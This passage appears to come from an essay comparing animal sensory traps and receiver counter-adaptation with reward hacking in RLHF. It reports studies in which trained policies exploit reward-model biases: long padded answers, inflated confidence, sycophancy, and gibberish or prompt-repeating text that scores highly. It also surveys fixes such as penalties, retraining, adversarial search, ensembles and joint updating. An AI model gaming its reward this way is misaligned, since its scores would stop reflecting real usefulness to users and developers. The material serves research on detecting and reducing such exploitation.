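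For the feeding test, the researchers kept fish without food for a day, then showed them two live fish in boxes that hid everything but the tail. A motor rocked the boxes to make the tails move. Fish from species without a conspicuous band bit the yellow-banded tail. Of the three species with conspicuous bands, two did not bite the tails and *Ameca splendens* seldom did. Females of these three species were still attracted to the band on a male but had largely stopped treating it as food.

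A higher threshold could not easily have achieved this. When researchers offered *Characodon audax*, a species without bands, a choice between a banded tail and a damselfly larva as long as the band, the fish attacked the tail first, which made the tail a supernormal stimulus. A fish with a threshold high enough to ignore tails would also ignore larvae and go hungry.

Feeding and mating are not completely separated, however. *Xenotoca variata*, which has a moderately bright band, ignored tails like its own but bit the brighter tails of other species. That looks more like a raised threshold for biting than a new ability to recognise tails. In pilot trials, *Ameca splendens* often bit the bands when a real larva was nearby, so its feeding response remained but needed some further stimulus. Both sexes had also become less likely to bite, which fits harm from wasted feeding better than harm that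 only females suffer in mating.

The chase-away model only partly fits these findings. It predicts that females will become less attracted to the ornament as males exaggerate it. The feeding response fell in species with more elaborate bands, but the sexual response did not.

The bands also harmed males. In *Ameca splendens* kept in outdoor ponds, males had lost an average of 5.1 mm² of tissue, or about 12%, from a band of about 44 mm². Females, which have no yellow band, had lost 1.6 mm², or about 4%, from the matching part of the tail. The researchers attributed the damage to bites. When they clipped the tails of 12 males, those that regrew more tissue lost more weight, though the result was only just significant. If only males in good condition can withstand these losses, the band may have become an honest signal of condition.

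### What the tails cost females

Separation is a counter-adaptation only if being fooled by the tails harmed females. Saldívar Lemus (2010), in *Coevolución antagonista*, looked for this harm in the same six species. Fifteen pregnant females of each species spent a week in tanks stocked with live larvae, next to a tank holding two males with bright bands.

Females of *Xenotoca eiseni*, a species with no band, spent about a fifth of their time watching or following the males and lost almost a tenth of their weight. Saldívar Lemus then tested ten more females of this species next to males with barely visible bands.

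| *Xenotoca eiseni* females | Next to males with bright bands | Next to males with faint bands |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent on males | 19.7% | 2.4% |
| Time spent looking for food | 0.8% | 10.9% |
| Larvae eaten per day | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Weight lost in a week | 9.8% | About 5% |

This is good evidence that the bright-banded males distracted females from foraging. The faint-banded males belonged to a different species, though, so females may have found them less interesting for some other reason. The explanation for the weight loss is also incomplete, because females next to the faint-banded males looked for food 13 times as much but ate hardly any more larvae, and that small difference was not significant. These females may have found other scraps, or saved energy by chasing males less.

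The evidence from comparing species is much weaker. If females of species with elaborate bands have learned to tell tails from larvae, they should eat more and lose less weight in this test. Two of the six species did not fit this prediction. *Characodon audax*, which has no band, ate the most larvae and lost almost no weight, while *Ameca splendens*, which has the brightest band, ate few larvae and lost 9.3% of its weight. Saldívar Lemus set both aside because the first seems to hunt mainly by movement and the second mainly eats plants.

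The remaining four species fell in the predicted order, but that would happen by chance one time in 24. The trend mostly disappears when all six species are included. Saldívar Lemus tested the dietary explanation by giving *Ameca splendens* live pondweed. The fish lost 6.0% of their weight instead of 9.3%, but this difference was not significant either.

Macías Garcia and Saldívar Lemus (2012), in *Foraging costs drive female resistance to a sensory trap*, reported that the ornament made females less efficient at foraging when the food looked like the ornament, and that it did not affect all species equally. These findings are convincing, but the title makes a stronger claim. A present cost in some species makes it more likely that past costs made other species resistant, but doesn't show that they did.

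### Adding a second cue

A receiver can also keep responding to the original stimulus and use another feature to check its source. Female sea lampreys do this with smell. Sea lampreys are jawless fish that swim up streams to breed, following the odour of lamprey larvae, which indicates a stream where young can survive. This odour contains a compound called 3kPZS. Mature males release the same compound from their gills, and females that are ready to spawn follow it to the males' nests. In some related species, larvae release 3kPZS but males don't signal with it, which suggests that the response to larvae came first and that males exploited it.

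This creates a problem for spawning females, because larvae live just downstream of the nests and sometimes among them. A female has a few days to a week to find a mate, so following larvae could waste much of her remaining life. Females use a second compound, PZS, as a cue that the source is a larva. PZS differs from 3kPZS by only two hydrogen atoms. Larvae release more PZS than 3kPZS, and males release far less. When a mixture contains at least as much PZS as 3kPZS, spawning females lose their preference for it.

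Skye Fissette and colleagues asked whether females also make this distinction earlier, while migrating. In *Sensory trap leads to reliable communication without a shift in nonsexual responses*, they used a 250-metre stretch of a Michigan river where an island divides the water into two channels. They extended the island with a plywood wall so odours in the two channels could not mix, and worked upstream of a barrier that kept out wild lampreys and their smells. At night they pumped odours into the channels, released tagged females downstream and used antennas to record which channel each female entered.

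The researchers made two synthetic mixtures of 3kPZS and PZS, one with the 1 to 10 ratio found in larvae and one with the 100 to 1 ratio found in males. Migrating females were attracted to each mixture when it was the only one in the river. When each channel contained a different mixture, the females showed no significant preference.

Females were again attracted to the natural odours of larvae and males when each was alone, but they preferred the larval odour when both were present. This preference probably doesn't come from PZS, because the natural odours differed less in their ratios (about 1 to 4 for larvae and 40 to 1 for males) than the synthetic mixtures did, yet only the natural odours produced a preference. Fissette and colleagues suspect that larvae release other attractive substances that males lack. They also acknowledge that migrating females might recognise male 3kPZS by a molecule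 the researchers did not test.

The comparison between the synthetic mixtures found no preference, but it could have missed a moderate one. Of the 140 females released, only 31 swam far enough to enter a channel, and with that number even a split of 21 to 10 would not have been significant on a simple test.

If the result holds, it makes sense, because responding to the smell of males does a migrating female little harm. She cannot spawn yet, so a male gains no mating by attracting her, and she doesn't home in on the source anyway. A stream that smells of males is also likely to be a suitable place to breed, so she has little reason to tell the two smells apart until she starts looking for a mate. Splitfins seem to have changed their response in the original context, feeding, while lampreys seem to have changed theirs only in the new one, mating.

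### Changing for another reason

German cockroaches show that a receiver's response to a signal can change for reasons unrelated to the signal. People kill these cockroaches with baits containing glucose and insecticide. Several populations have evolved an aversion to glucose, which now stimulates the taste cells that normally detect unpleasant substances. Cockroaches with the aversion avoid the bait and survive.

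The aversion interferes with mating because a courting male offers the female a sugary secretion from glands on his back. She has to climb onto him to eat it, which puts her where he can grasp her. Males rarely mate without the secretion. In *Nutritional condition affects tergal gland secretion and courtship success of male cockroaches*, all the males with working glands mated, but only 10% mated after researchers sealed the glands with glue. It isn't clear that females gain anything from the meal. Starving females that could eat the secretion lived for 15.0 days on average, against 13.2 days for those that could not, but the difference was not significant.

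The gift consists largely of maltose and maltotriose, sugars made of two and three linked glucose units. Glucose-averse females accept both at first. But *Rapid evolution of an adaptive taste polymorphism disrupts courtship behavior* (Wada-Katsumata, Hatano and colleagues, 2022) showed that the females' saliva quickly breaks the sugars down into glucose, so the gift begins to taste bad while the female is eating it. In successful courtships, ordinary females fed for about six or seven seconds at a time, and glucose-averse females for less than four. Ordinary males often failed to grasp a glucose-averse female before she climbed off.

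The researchers confirmed the cause by adding fructose, which glucose-averse females don't avoid, to the glands of ordinary males. The females then fed for longer and mated more often. This evidence is unusually direct because the experiment changed the signal itself and restored the response.

Glucose-averse males have less trouble. In a follow-up study, *Gustatory polymorphism mediates a new adaptive courtship strategy*, Wada-Katsumata, Hatano and Schal (2023) found that these males mated about as successfully with glucose-averse females as with ordinary ones. Their gift contained 2.5 times as much maltotriose as ordinary males' gift and only a fifth as much glucose. Saliva breaks down maltotriose more slowly than maltose. When the researchers mixed the gifts with saliva, glucose rose significantly within 10 seconds in the ordinary males' gift, but only by the five-minute measurement in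 the glucose-averse males' gift. Glucose-averse males also grasped glucose-averse females sooner, within about 2.2 seconds of feeding, whereas ordinary males needed 3.3 to 3.9 seconds.

One possible explanation is that the aversion gene itself changes how males court. To test this, the researchers interbred the two strains for eight generations and then separated the descendants into glucose-accepting and glucose-averse lines. Males from the two lines did not differ in their gifts, speed or mating success, so the courtship traits don't seem to be a side effect of the aversion. This is consistent with Wada-Katsumata and colleagues' preferred explanation, that males evolved the traits because females had changed.

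That explanation is plausible but unproven. The study compared one ordinary strain, collected in Florida in 1947, with one glucose-averse strain, collected there in 1989. Two strains that have lived apart for decades can differ for many reasons. Comparing replicate populations, some with glucose bait and some without, would show whether males repeatedly evolve the same gift after females become averse to glucose.

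The females' new response also harms them where there is no bait. *Changes in the Peripheral Chemosensory System Drive Adaptive Shifts in Food Preferences* points out that glucose-averse cockroaches learn to avoid harmless foods containing glucose, which lowers their fitness. Females may have reduced the harm to their mating in another way, since the saliva of glucose-averse females has about half the sugar-splitting activity of ordinary saliva.

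### When receivers do not change

Some receivers keep responding to signals that harm them. Male bees of certain species waste time and energy trying to mate with *Ophrys* orchids, and they carry pollen between flowers as they do so. Florian Schiestl and colleagues showed in 1999 that one of these orchids produces the same scent compounds as the female bee it mimics.

Whether he should respond depends on how often the scent comes from a real female. Let p be the fraction of his encounters with the scent that involve females, b the benefit of finding one, and c the cost of being deceived. Responding pays on average if

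p × b > (1 − p) × c

Suppose a male gains 20 times as much from finding a female as he loses from visiting an orchid (b = 20, c = 1). He should then respond as long as more than about 5% of the scents he meets come from females, because he would lose much more by ignoring the scent altogether than by occasionally courting a flower.

It would be better still to tell the two apart, but a male that tries will sometimes reject a real female. Suppose that a more discriminating male avoids every orchid and wrongly rejects a fraction e of females. Compared with a male that responds to everything, he gains

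(1 − p) × c − p × e × b

per encounter. If he wrongly rejects 1% of females and 10% of the scents come from orchids, he saves 0.10 by avoiding orchids and loses 0.18 by missing females. His discrimination leaves him worse off. If half of the scents come from orchids, he saves 0.50 and loses only 0.10. With these numbers, orchids have to make up more than a sixth of his encounters before discrimination pays.

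A deceiver can prosper for a long time if it stays rare compared with what it mimics. Richard Dawkins called this the rare-enemy effect. His example was the anglerfish, which attracts small fish with a lure that looks like a worm. Few small fish ever meet an anglerfish, and a fish that refused everything wormlike would miss a great deal of food. The same reasoning suggests that as deceivers become common, selection on receivers to detect them gets stronger, so deceivers' success can undermine their deception.

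Receivers can also reduce the harm without evolving a new response. Male wasps that pollinate some Australian orchids tend to avoid a place where an orchid has recently deceived them. They keep responding to the same scent elsewhere, so they waste less time on orchids but can still find females.

Receivers can be slow to evolve better discrimination, even when it would benefit them, if they have less at stake than the signaller. In 1979 Dawkins and John Krebs named this the life-dinner principle. A rabbit caught by a fox loses its life, while a fox that fails to catch a rabbit loses only its dinner, so selection acts more strongly on rabbits to escape than on foxes to catch them. Similarly, an orchid that depends on deceived males produces no seed if none visit, whereas each deceived male loses only a few minutes. We would expect orchids to improve their mimicry faster than males improve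 their discrimination, if both have enough genetic variation for selection to act on.

Finally, a signal that exploits a bias may persist because it does little or no harm. For example, the sand hoods that attract female fiddler crabs also give them some cover from predators. If females benefit from responding to the signal, selection does not favour resistance to it, regardless of how the response began.

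The common cuckoo, a brood parasite, lays her egg in another bird's nest, and the chick usually throws out the host's own eggs or young. Under the life-dinner principle, the cuckoo has an advantage, because a cuckoo that fools no host leaves no offspring, while a host that accepts a cuckoo egg loses one brood and may breed again. But a whole brood is a heavy loss, so selection on hosts can also be strong where cuckoos are common.

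Cuckoos in central Japan began laying eggs in the nests of azure-winged magpies only in the second half of the twentieth century. Hiroshi Nakamura and colleagues compared magpie populations that cuckoos had been using for different lengths of time, and found that those with the longest exposure were more likely to reject foreign eggs. Even these populations had been exposed for only a few decades, which suggests that hosts can acquire defences quickly.

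The comparison doesn't show how much of the change was genetic. Magpies may have learned to recognise cuckoos or their eggs, and some may already have carried genes for rejecting strange eggs before the cuckoos arrived. A population without such genes would depend on new mutations, and could go on raising cuckoos for much longer.

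## Does changing the reward model work like counter-adaptation?

Splitfins probably needed many generations to stop biting yellow tails, whereas developers can train a new reward model in hours and choose what to change. Developers' methods still resemble how animal receivers respond to harmful signals, and each resemblance gives a prediction about what the policy will do next.

| Change to the reward model | Closest animal response | Prediction |
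|---|---|---|
| Penalise one overrated feature | Higher threshold for one stimulus | Exploitation moves to other features |
| Retrain on answers that exploit it | Separated contexts, as in splitfins | Exploitation falls, and ordinary answers keep their scores |
| Combine several reward models | Second cue, if their errors are independent | Exploitation falls only where their errors differ |
| Check answers by a separate method | Second cue, as in lampreys | Exploitation falls |

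Splitfins changed their response to yellow bands in feeding but not in mating. Similarly, a retrained reward model could stop scoring lists highly where they add nothing but still do so in how-to guides.

A general rise in threshold has no useful equivalent in a reward model. A female that is harder to excite mates less often, but a policy has to answer every prompt. If developers subtract a constant c from every score, the exact solution gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(y) × exp((r(y) − c)/β). The factor exp(−c/β) is the same for every answer, so it cancels and the policy doesn't change. Halving every score has the same effect as doubling β, which weakens both improvement and exploitation. A higher threshold helps only if it applies to particular features.

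### Correcting one bias

The simplest correction subtracts a penalty for the overrated feature. For length, training can use

corrected score = r − λ × (number of tokens) / 100

where λ sets the size of the penalty. With λ at 8, an answer that is 50 tokens longer than another must score four points higher to beat it.

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues tested whether such a penalty moves exploitation elsewhere in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026). They trained a small Llama policy against a Skywork reward model with λ at 0, 4 and 8, with four runs at each value. They measured how long the policy's answers were, how much confidence it expressed and how accurate it was on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions with open-ended answers.

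| Measure | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened the answers, but the policy became more confident and less accurate. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy unchanged, so the penalty caused both changes. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed the same.

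Lamparth and colleagues interpret this as optimisation pressure moving from length to confidence, as the animal comparison predicts. A simpler possibility is that phrases such as "I'm not certain" use tokens, so a length penalty favours dropping them even if the reward model has no preference for confidence. Very short answers may also leave the policy fewer tokens to work out the right answer. Repeating the experiment with a reward model whose bias against hedging has been removed, which Fein and colleagues have shown how to do, could separate these explanations. If confidence still rose, the length penalty alone would be enough to explain it.

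The prediction that exploitation moves elsewhere is also too simple, as a version of Lamparth and colleagues' mathematical example shows. Suppose the reward model adds up an answer's length, confidence and quality. Among the starting policy's answers, each feature is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Length has a correlation of −0.5 with confidence, because longer answers hedge more, and 0.3 with quality, while confidence and quality are uncorrelated. With β at 1, training raises the average of each feature by the sum of its covariances with all three features, including itself.

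| Average after training | Length | Confidence | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward counts all three | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Reward no longer counts length | −0.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The correction ends the drift towards long answers, but confidence doubles and quality falls. If the correlation between length and confidence were +0.5 instead, the same correction would lower confidence from 1.5 to 1.0. Removing a bias therefore increases exploitation of features that are negatively correlated with the biased feature, and reduces exploitation of those that are positively correlated with it. Lamparth and colleagues call a change in either direction "substitution" if true reward doesn't rise, so the term covers more than replacing one exploited feature with another.

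Correlations of this kind exist but don't always have the expected effect. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses from eight language models to posts in which Reddit users had judged the poster to be at fault. Responses that took the poster's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for the model and the post. In the training experiment, a length penalty did not significantly change the policy's sycophancy, although this correlation suggests that it might increase it.

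Ordinary benchmarks can't detect these side effects because they use a fixed set of answers, while the side effects depend on correlations among the answers the policy can write. Lamparth and colleagues proved that the same correction to the same reward model can improve one starting policy without side effects and lower the true reward of another, even though every such benchmark gives identical results in both cases. This holds even if the benchmark has access to the true reward. They also reviewed 30 published works on correcting biases. Twelve reported that the trained policy had improved, but none tracked enough other features to show that the bias had gone without another replacing it.

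Their retest of one published correction shows that a method can nearly remove the correlation between score and length across pooled prompts and still leave a length bias within prompts. The method estimates how scores vary with length and subtracts the trend. With all prompts pooled, the average strength of the correlation fell from 0.316 to 0.037 across five reward models. But a policy gains reward by producing higher-scoring answers to the same prompt, and within prompts the four newest reward models now favoured shorter answers. In three of them, the correlation was stronger than before the correction. On school mathematics problems, all five favoured longer answers.

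*MiniMax-M1* (2025), a report by the company MiniMax, similarly describes reward models that gave long answers higher scores regardless of the quality of the reasoning. Corrections made before training often failed once training began. MiniMax therefore monitored length during training and recalibrated the reward model whenever answers grew longer without getting better.

If exploitation moves to another trait, that trait may be the one the policy can produce most easily. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracked several biases during training with rewards based on a written checklist. In almost every run, the exploiting behaviour increased by at least 40% within 100 steps of starting. The exception was a bias towards a rigid format, which the small policy had trouble producing.

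### Retraining on the policy's own answers

A penalty treats every long answer alike, whereas a retrained reward model could learn to mark down padding and still reward thoroughness. To teach it the difference, developers need judgements of answers that contain the padding. Iterated RLHF collects them in rounds:

1. The current policy writes pairs of answers.
2. A judge picks the better answer in each pair.
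3. Developers train a new reward model on these choices.
4. They optimise a policy against it, and this policy writes the answers for the next round.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested different ways of carrying information forward across four rounds of RLHF, and ran most versions eight times. In each round, a gold reward model with seven billion parameters acted as the judge, comparing answers for 1,000 prompts. The reward models that learned from it had 70 million parameters, and the policy had 410 million.

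Retraining helped. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy passed a KL divergence of about 200. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the original model kept a positive gold score even at high divergence, whichever data the reward model had been trained on. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth. Part of the remaining gap did not show in the average scores. When Wolf and colleagues compared the whole distribution of scores from the two reward models, the mismatch grew again at high divergence in every round.

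They tried three ways of choosing the training data: using only the newest comparisons, sampling from all rounds while keeping the total constant, and pooling everything. Pooling worked best, especially at divergences between 50 and 200.

Part of that advantage may come from having more data, since the pooled set was four times as large by the fourth round. But the version that used only the newest comparisons had no more data than the first round and still did much better, though it had only four runs. So it matters which answers are judged, as well as how many. The older comparisons may also help because a policy that restarts has to pass through the same kinds of answers again, and a reward model trained only on the newest ones may no longer score them correctly.

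The choice of where to restart the policy mattered too. Restarting from the original model each time was the most reliable option. Continuing from the latest policy was the worst when that policy had already overoptimised: its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round, even though the reward model kept changing. A compromise was to start from

(1 − η) × previous starting point + η × latest policy

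applied to the models' parameters, with η between 0 and 1. This improved steadily on average but could not rescue the runs that had overoptimised most.

Evolution has only the worst of these options, because each generation of male splitfins starts from the signals of the last and cannot return to its ancestors' plain tails whenever females change. Much of the success of iterated RLHF may therefore come from resetting the sender (the policy), and the animal cases are no guide to the effects of doing that.

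The judge in the experiment was also a gold model without human weaknesses. Its verdicts were consistent, and Wolf and colleagues treated them as the truth. If human judges prefer answers that agree with their own mistakes, they will show that preference in every new round of comparisons, and retraining will not remove it.

### Searching for overrated answers

Ordinary retraining corrects a weakness only after a policy has exploited it. Adversarial training looks for weaknesses first. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a separate policy, the adversary, to write answers that a target reward model overrates. To identify such answers without asking people, they used a second reward model for comparison. The adversary's reward was

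R₁(y) − λR₂(y)

where R₁ is the target's score, R₂ is the second model's score and λ was between 8 and 12. This applied only if R₁ rated the answer above the starting policy's average for the same prompt. Otherwise the adversary received a much lower reward. It therefore did best with answers that the target liked and the second model strongly disliked.

The researchers kept the answers with the most extreme disagreement and paired each with a fairly good ordinary answer, which they labelled as better. They added about 1,000 such pairs to the original data, trained a new reward model from scratch and searched again. After two rounds, the search no longer succeeded.

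The search was very effective against reward models that ranked near the top of a leading benchmark. Human judges confirmed that the adversary's answer was worse than the ordinary one in all sampled pairs for a Skywork model, 83% for a 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model and 79% for a 340-billion-parameter one. The Skywork model gave high scores to answers that only repeated the prompt, the smaller Nemotron model did not penalise gibberish in the middle of a long text, and the larger one scored answers without punctuation too highly. These weaknesses resemble the gull's striped rod much more than a preference for long answers does, because nobody would have thought to include such answers in a preference dataset.

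Policies trained against the hardened reward models kept improving for two to three times as many steps as policies trained against ordinary ones. Their best scores were only slightly higher, so the main gain was in stability. The hardened model scored slightly higher on a standard benchmark (84.0% against 83.3%). This fits the prediction from splitfins, because the reward model stopped responding to the fakes but still responded to good answers. The procedure used three times as much computing time as ordinary RLHF.

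RRM, a method that needs less compute, also worked fairly well. It adds comparisons with random answers taken from other prompts. This resembles Kamo's training of bird-recognising networks, which responded less to unfamiliar images when they had to reject random patterns during training. Examples from the adversary gave more stable training than random ones, but adding many more than 1,000 made the resulting policy worse, perhaps because the adversary's answers were too similar to each other.

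Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that the method misses answers that both reward models overrate. It misses them because the adversary gets no reward for writing them.

In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) also use an adversary, but they leave the reward model unchanged while the adversary searches for exploits. They train an "auditor" to detect exploitation from the reward model's internal activity. An auditor trained on one kind of task helped to suppress exploits in others. An adversary trained to cheat on coding tasks also became more sycophantic, although it was not rewarded for sycophancy. If different exploits produce similar activity inside a reward model, an auditor could detect exploitation even after it has moved to a new feature, which a penalty on one feature cannot do.

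### Ensembles and shared errors

Spawning female lampreys respond to the male's odour unless a second compound indicates that it came from larvae. An ensemble of reward models is meant to give training a similar second cue. Several reward models score each answer, and developers combine the scores by taking the average, taking the lowest, or subtracting a penalty for disagreement.

| Answer | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average | Lowest |
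|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, good | 2.0 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Bad, but one model overrates it | 6.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Bad, but all three overrate it | 6.0 | 5.5 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 5.5 |

The average still prefers the second answer to the first, while the lowest score correctly rejects it. No method rejects the third.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste et al., 2023) found that the two cautious methods, taking the lowest score and penalising disagreement among the reward models, reduced overoptimisation. With reinforcement learning, they also needed a small KL penalty.

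Disagreement is informative mainly about strange answers. Bukharin and colleagues compared the disagreement between two reward models with the gold score and found a correlation of −0.05 for ordinary answers and −0.70 for the adversary's. Penalising disagreement throughout training therefore protects against strange answers but adds noise to the scores of ordinary ones.

How much an ensemble helps depends on whether its members make the same mistakes. Suppose that each of three reward models overrates 5% of strange answers. If their errors are independent, all three will overrate only about one strange answer in 8,000. If four-fifths of each model's errors come from a source common to all three, they will all overrate at least one in 25, and a policy under training will find such answers easily.

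Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, compared two kinds of reward model ensemble. In one kind, the members differed only in the random seed for the final training on preferences. In the other, they came from separately pretrained language models. Both kinds did better than a single reward model, and the separately pretrained ensembles generalised better than those that varied only the seed. But neither kind eliminated exploitation, because on some features every member made similar errors.

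Christian and colleagues showed that reward models built on Llama and Gemma can keep different preferences even after identical training. The difference persisted in one pair of reward models trained on more than 630,000 comparisons with a method designed to preserve the language model's abilities. In the underlying language models, the gap between "Love" and "Freedom" generally widened as the models got larger. An ensemble of reward models built entirely on Llama would probably share Llama's preferences, and making its members larger might not help.

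A result from Bukharin and colleagues suggests that an AI judge may also share the weaknesses of a reward model built on the same base model. A large Llama model, acting as judge, counted 99% of attempted attacks on the Skywork model as successful and 82% of those on the larger Nemotron model, but only 24% of those on the smaller Nemotron model, which is built on Llama. Human judges counted 83% of the attacks on that smaller model as successful. This is only one case, and the human and AI judges did not assess the same number of answers.

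These findings suggest that whether an ensemble can remove a bias depends on where the bias comes from. Biases that arise by chance in the final training differ between members, so almost any ensemble should reduce them. Reducing biases from pretraining requires members built on different language models. Biases in the human judgements will affect every member trained on them, however varied the members are. An ensemble might therefore stop rewarding triple spaces between words but still reward agreement with the user's mistakes.

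Developers often reduce the computation that ensembles need in ways that also make their members more alike. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) replaced three reward models with one network that has three output layers, which had less overoptimisation than a single reward model. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which ensembles that adapted more of the network protected better against exploitation than ensembles that differed only in their output layers. Sharing a network seems to preserve some, but not all, of an ensemble's benefit.

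Wolf and colleagues tried combining the reward models from successive rounds. With the small reward models, averaging their scores or their parameters did no better than using the newest one alone. With models of 160 million parameters, using the average or lowest score did nearly as well as pooling all the data.

### Updating both models together

Iterated RLHF changes the reward model between rounds. Some newer methods change it during policy training, at every step or every few steps, which is closer to coevolution in animals.

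*Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) applied joint updating to mathematics. Its reward model receives the problem, the policy's answer and a reference answer. At each step, the policy writes 16 answers per problem, the reward model scores them, and the policy learns from the scores. The reward model then learns from a new pair of answers, one correct and one wrong. A program picks the correct answer by comparing final answers with the reference, and a language model creates the wrong one by rewriting the correct answer so that it reaches a wrong result.

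In a test on 1,098 answers, 96% of those the program accepted were correct, but it accepted only 63% of the correct ones because it often failed to read answers in unusual formats. The program is therefore a reliable source of correct examples, but its rejections are not reliable evidence that an answer is wrong.

Hong and colleagues trained two small policies and averaged their accuracy over five sets of mathematics problems.

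| Source of reward | Qwen policy | Llama policy |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 54.9% | 38.5% |
| Fixed reward model | 38.9% | 24.8% |
| Program only | 57.5% | 42.2% |
| Reward model updated at each step | 58.0% | 42.7% |

With a fixed reward model, the Qwen policy's reward jumped almost to the maximum after about 120 steps, while its accuracy collapsed. When the reward model was updated jointly with the policy, the reward stayed around the middle of the range and accuracy kept improving.

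On a standard test, the fixed reward model scored 89.4% and the updated one stayed near 89.7% throughout training. Updating barely changed the reward model's accuracy on ordinary answers but made it much harder to exploit, which supports Lamparth and colleagues' argument that fixed benchmarks don't measure what matters.

This is the best evidence for the prediction that an independent second cue reduces exploitation. The program doesn't share the reward model's weaknesses, just as the lamprey's second compound doesn't come mainly from the males. But the program alone did almost as well as the full method, so it may have provided most of the protection. In mathematics, developers with such a program hardly need a reward model.

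Updating the reward model is not enough on its own. In *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026), simply updating the reward model during training quickly lowered its accuracy towards chance and produced a worse policy than a fixed reward model did. Updating helped only with added techniques to balance the training. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) alternates between updating the reward model on fresh choices from a simulated judge and updating the policy. It reports that earlier methods of this kind improved for a while and then collapsed, and that a small change to the policy's update rule prevented the collapse.

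Methods also differ in what the reward model learns from. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) trains a model to write critiques and scores them with a second model, recalibrated at every step on examples with human feedback. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) gives the reward model access to the policy's internal activity so that it can track changes in the policy. In *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026), the reward model improves through self-supervised training on the policy's current answers.

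Self-supervision can make a reward model's scores more consistent, but it supplies no outside evidence that an answer is bad. A splitfin that mistakes a tail for food gets such evidence when it bites and gets nothing to eat. A reward model that overrates an answer and then learns from its own scores may only reinforce the mistake. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that policies and evaluators that adapt to each other often settle on shared blind spots instead of removing them. The risk is probably greatest for advice and essays, where no program can check the answer and new human judgements may have the same biases as the old ones.

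## Do these arms races settle, cycle or run away?

When senders and receivers keep adapting to each other, the contest may settle, cycle or escalate. McCoy and Haig describe one way it can continue, the "proxy treadmill". A receiver chooses senders by a proxy for quality, and senders evolve ways to raise the proxy without improving in quality. The receiver then demands more of the proxy or adds a second test, which senders start to exploit too. John and colleagues expect such contests to be unstable, with signals growing larger (escalation) and more complicated (elaboration).

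McCoy and Haig's main example is a hormone that human embryos make. In early pregnancy an embryo survives only while its mother's ovary makes progesterone. In most mammals the mother's luteinizing hormone keeps the ovary making progesterone, so her body can end a pregnancy by withholding luteinizing hormone. But the embryos of monkeys, apes and horses make a similar hormone, chorionic gonadotropin, which has the same effect. McCoy and Haig suggest that this hormone began as a forgery that bypassed the mother's tests. Mothers then evolved to require far more of it, and the amount an embryo could produce became a fair guide to its health.

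Embryos also seem to have shortcuts that raise the hormone level without making them healthier. Humans have six copies of a gene for part of the hormone, and rhesus macaques have three. The hormone also stays in the blood much longer than luteinizing hormone, which it imitates. Luteinizing hormone has a half-life of 21 to 25 minutes, while the human embryo's hormone has a half-life of 11 to 462 hours.

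Researchers have measured the gene copies and the half-lives, but McCoy and Haig inferred the order of the evolutionary changes. Two facts support their inference. The embryonic hormone evolved separately in primates and horses, and mammals without it don't show the steep rise in how much hormone a pregnancy needs.

Red colour in male birds and fish may have a similar history. Many biologists think females prefer red males because red pigments called carotenoids indicate good health. John and colleagues point out that some male fish make other red pigments, which may be easier to produce, and that some male birds have feather structures that make the same amount of pigment look brighter. If such a structure made every male look 25% redder, females could restore the old standard by demanding 25% more red. They could also start judging males by how vigorously they dance.

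Females that add a new test may still be unable to drop the old one. A female that ignores redness while other females still prefer it will tend to have dull sons that struggle to find mates. McCoy and Haig call a preference that survives in this way "aesthetic residue". They compare the female's position to that of Princeton University, which began trying to stop grade inflation in 2004 and ended the attempt in 2014 after no similar university had joined in.

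The treadmill is a verbal argument, however, and it doesn't predict when a contest will stop. For that, biologists use mathematical models.

### Escalation, retreat and indifference

In 2001 Sergey Gavrilets and colleagues published a model of conflict over how often females mate. Males always gain from another mating, while females do best at an intermediate rate. Rowe, Cameron and Day (2005), in *Escalation, Retreat, and Female Indifference as Alternative Outcomes of Sexually Antagonistic Coevolution*, extended it. In their version, a female mates with a male she meets with probability

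w = 1 / [1 + exp(−S(P − T))]

P is the strength of the male's signal. T is the female's threshold, the signal strength at which she mates half the time. S is her sensitivity, which sets how steeply her response rises with signal strength.

Suppose a female does best by mating in half of her encounters, and males have evolved a signal of 5. She could reduce her mating rate in several ways.

| Female's response | Chance of mating at P = 5 | Chance of mating at P = 6 |
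|---|---|---|
| Original (S = 1, T = 3) | 88% | 95% |
| Higher threshold (S = 1, T = 5) | 50% | 73% |
| Lower sensitivity (S = 0.1, T = 3) | 55% | 57% |
| Indifference (S = 0) | 50% | 50% |

A higher threshold helps a female only until males evolve a stronger signal, and it selects for such a signal. Lower sensitivity removes most of that selection pressure. Gavrilets and colleagues let only the threshold evolve and found that signal and threshold could escalate without limit, much as in the chase-away model. Rowe and colleagues let sensitivity evolve, and the results depended on what other selection acted on the two sexes.

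| What evolves in females | Other natural selection | Male signal | Females |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | None | Escalates | Keep raising the threshold |
| Sensitivity | None, and females mate too rarely without the signal | Escalates | Become nearly indifferent |
| Sensitivity | On the male signal | Retreats to the size best for survival | Become indifferent |
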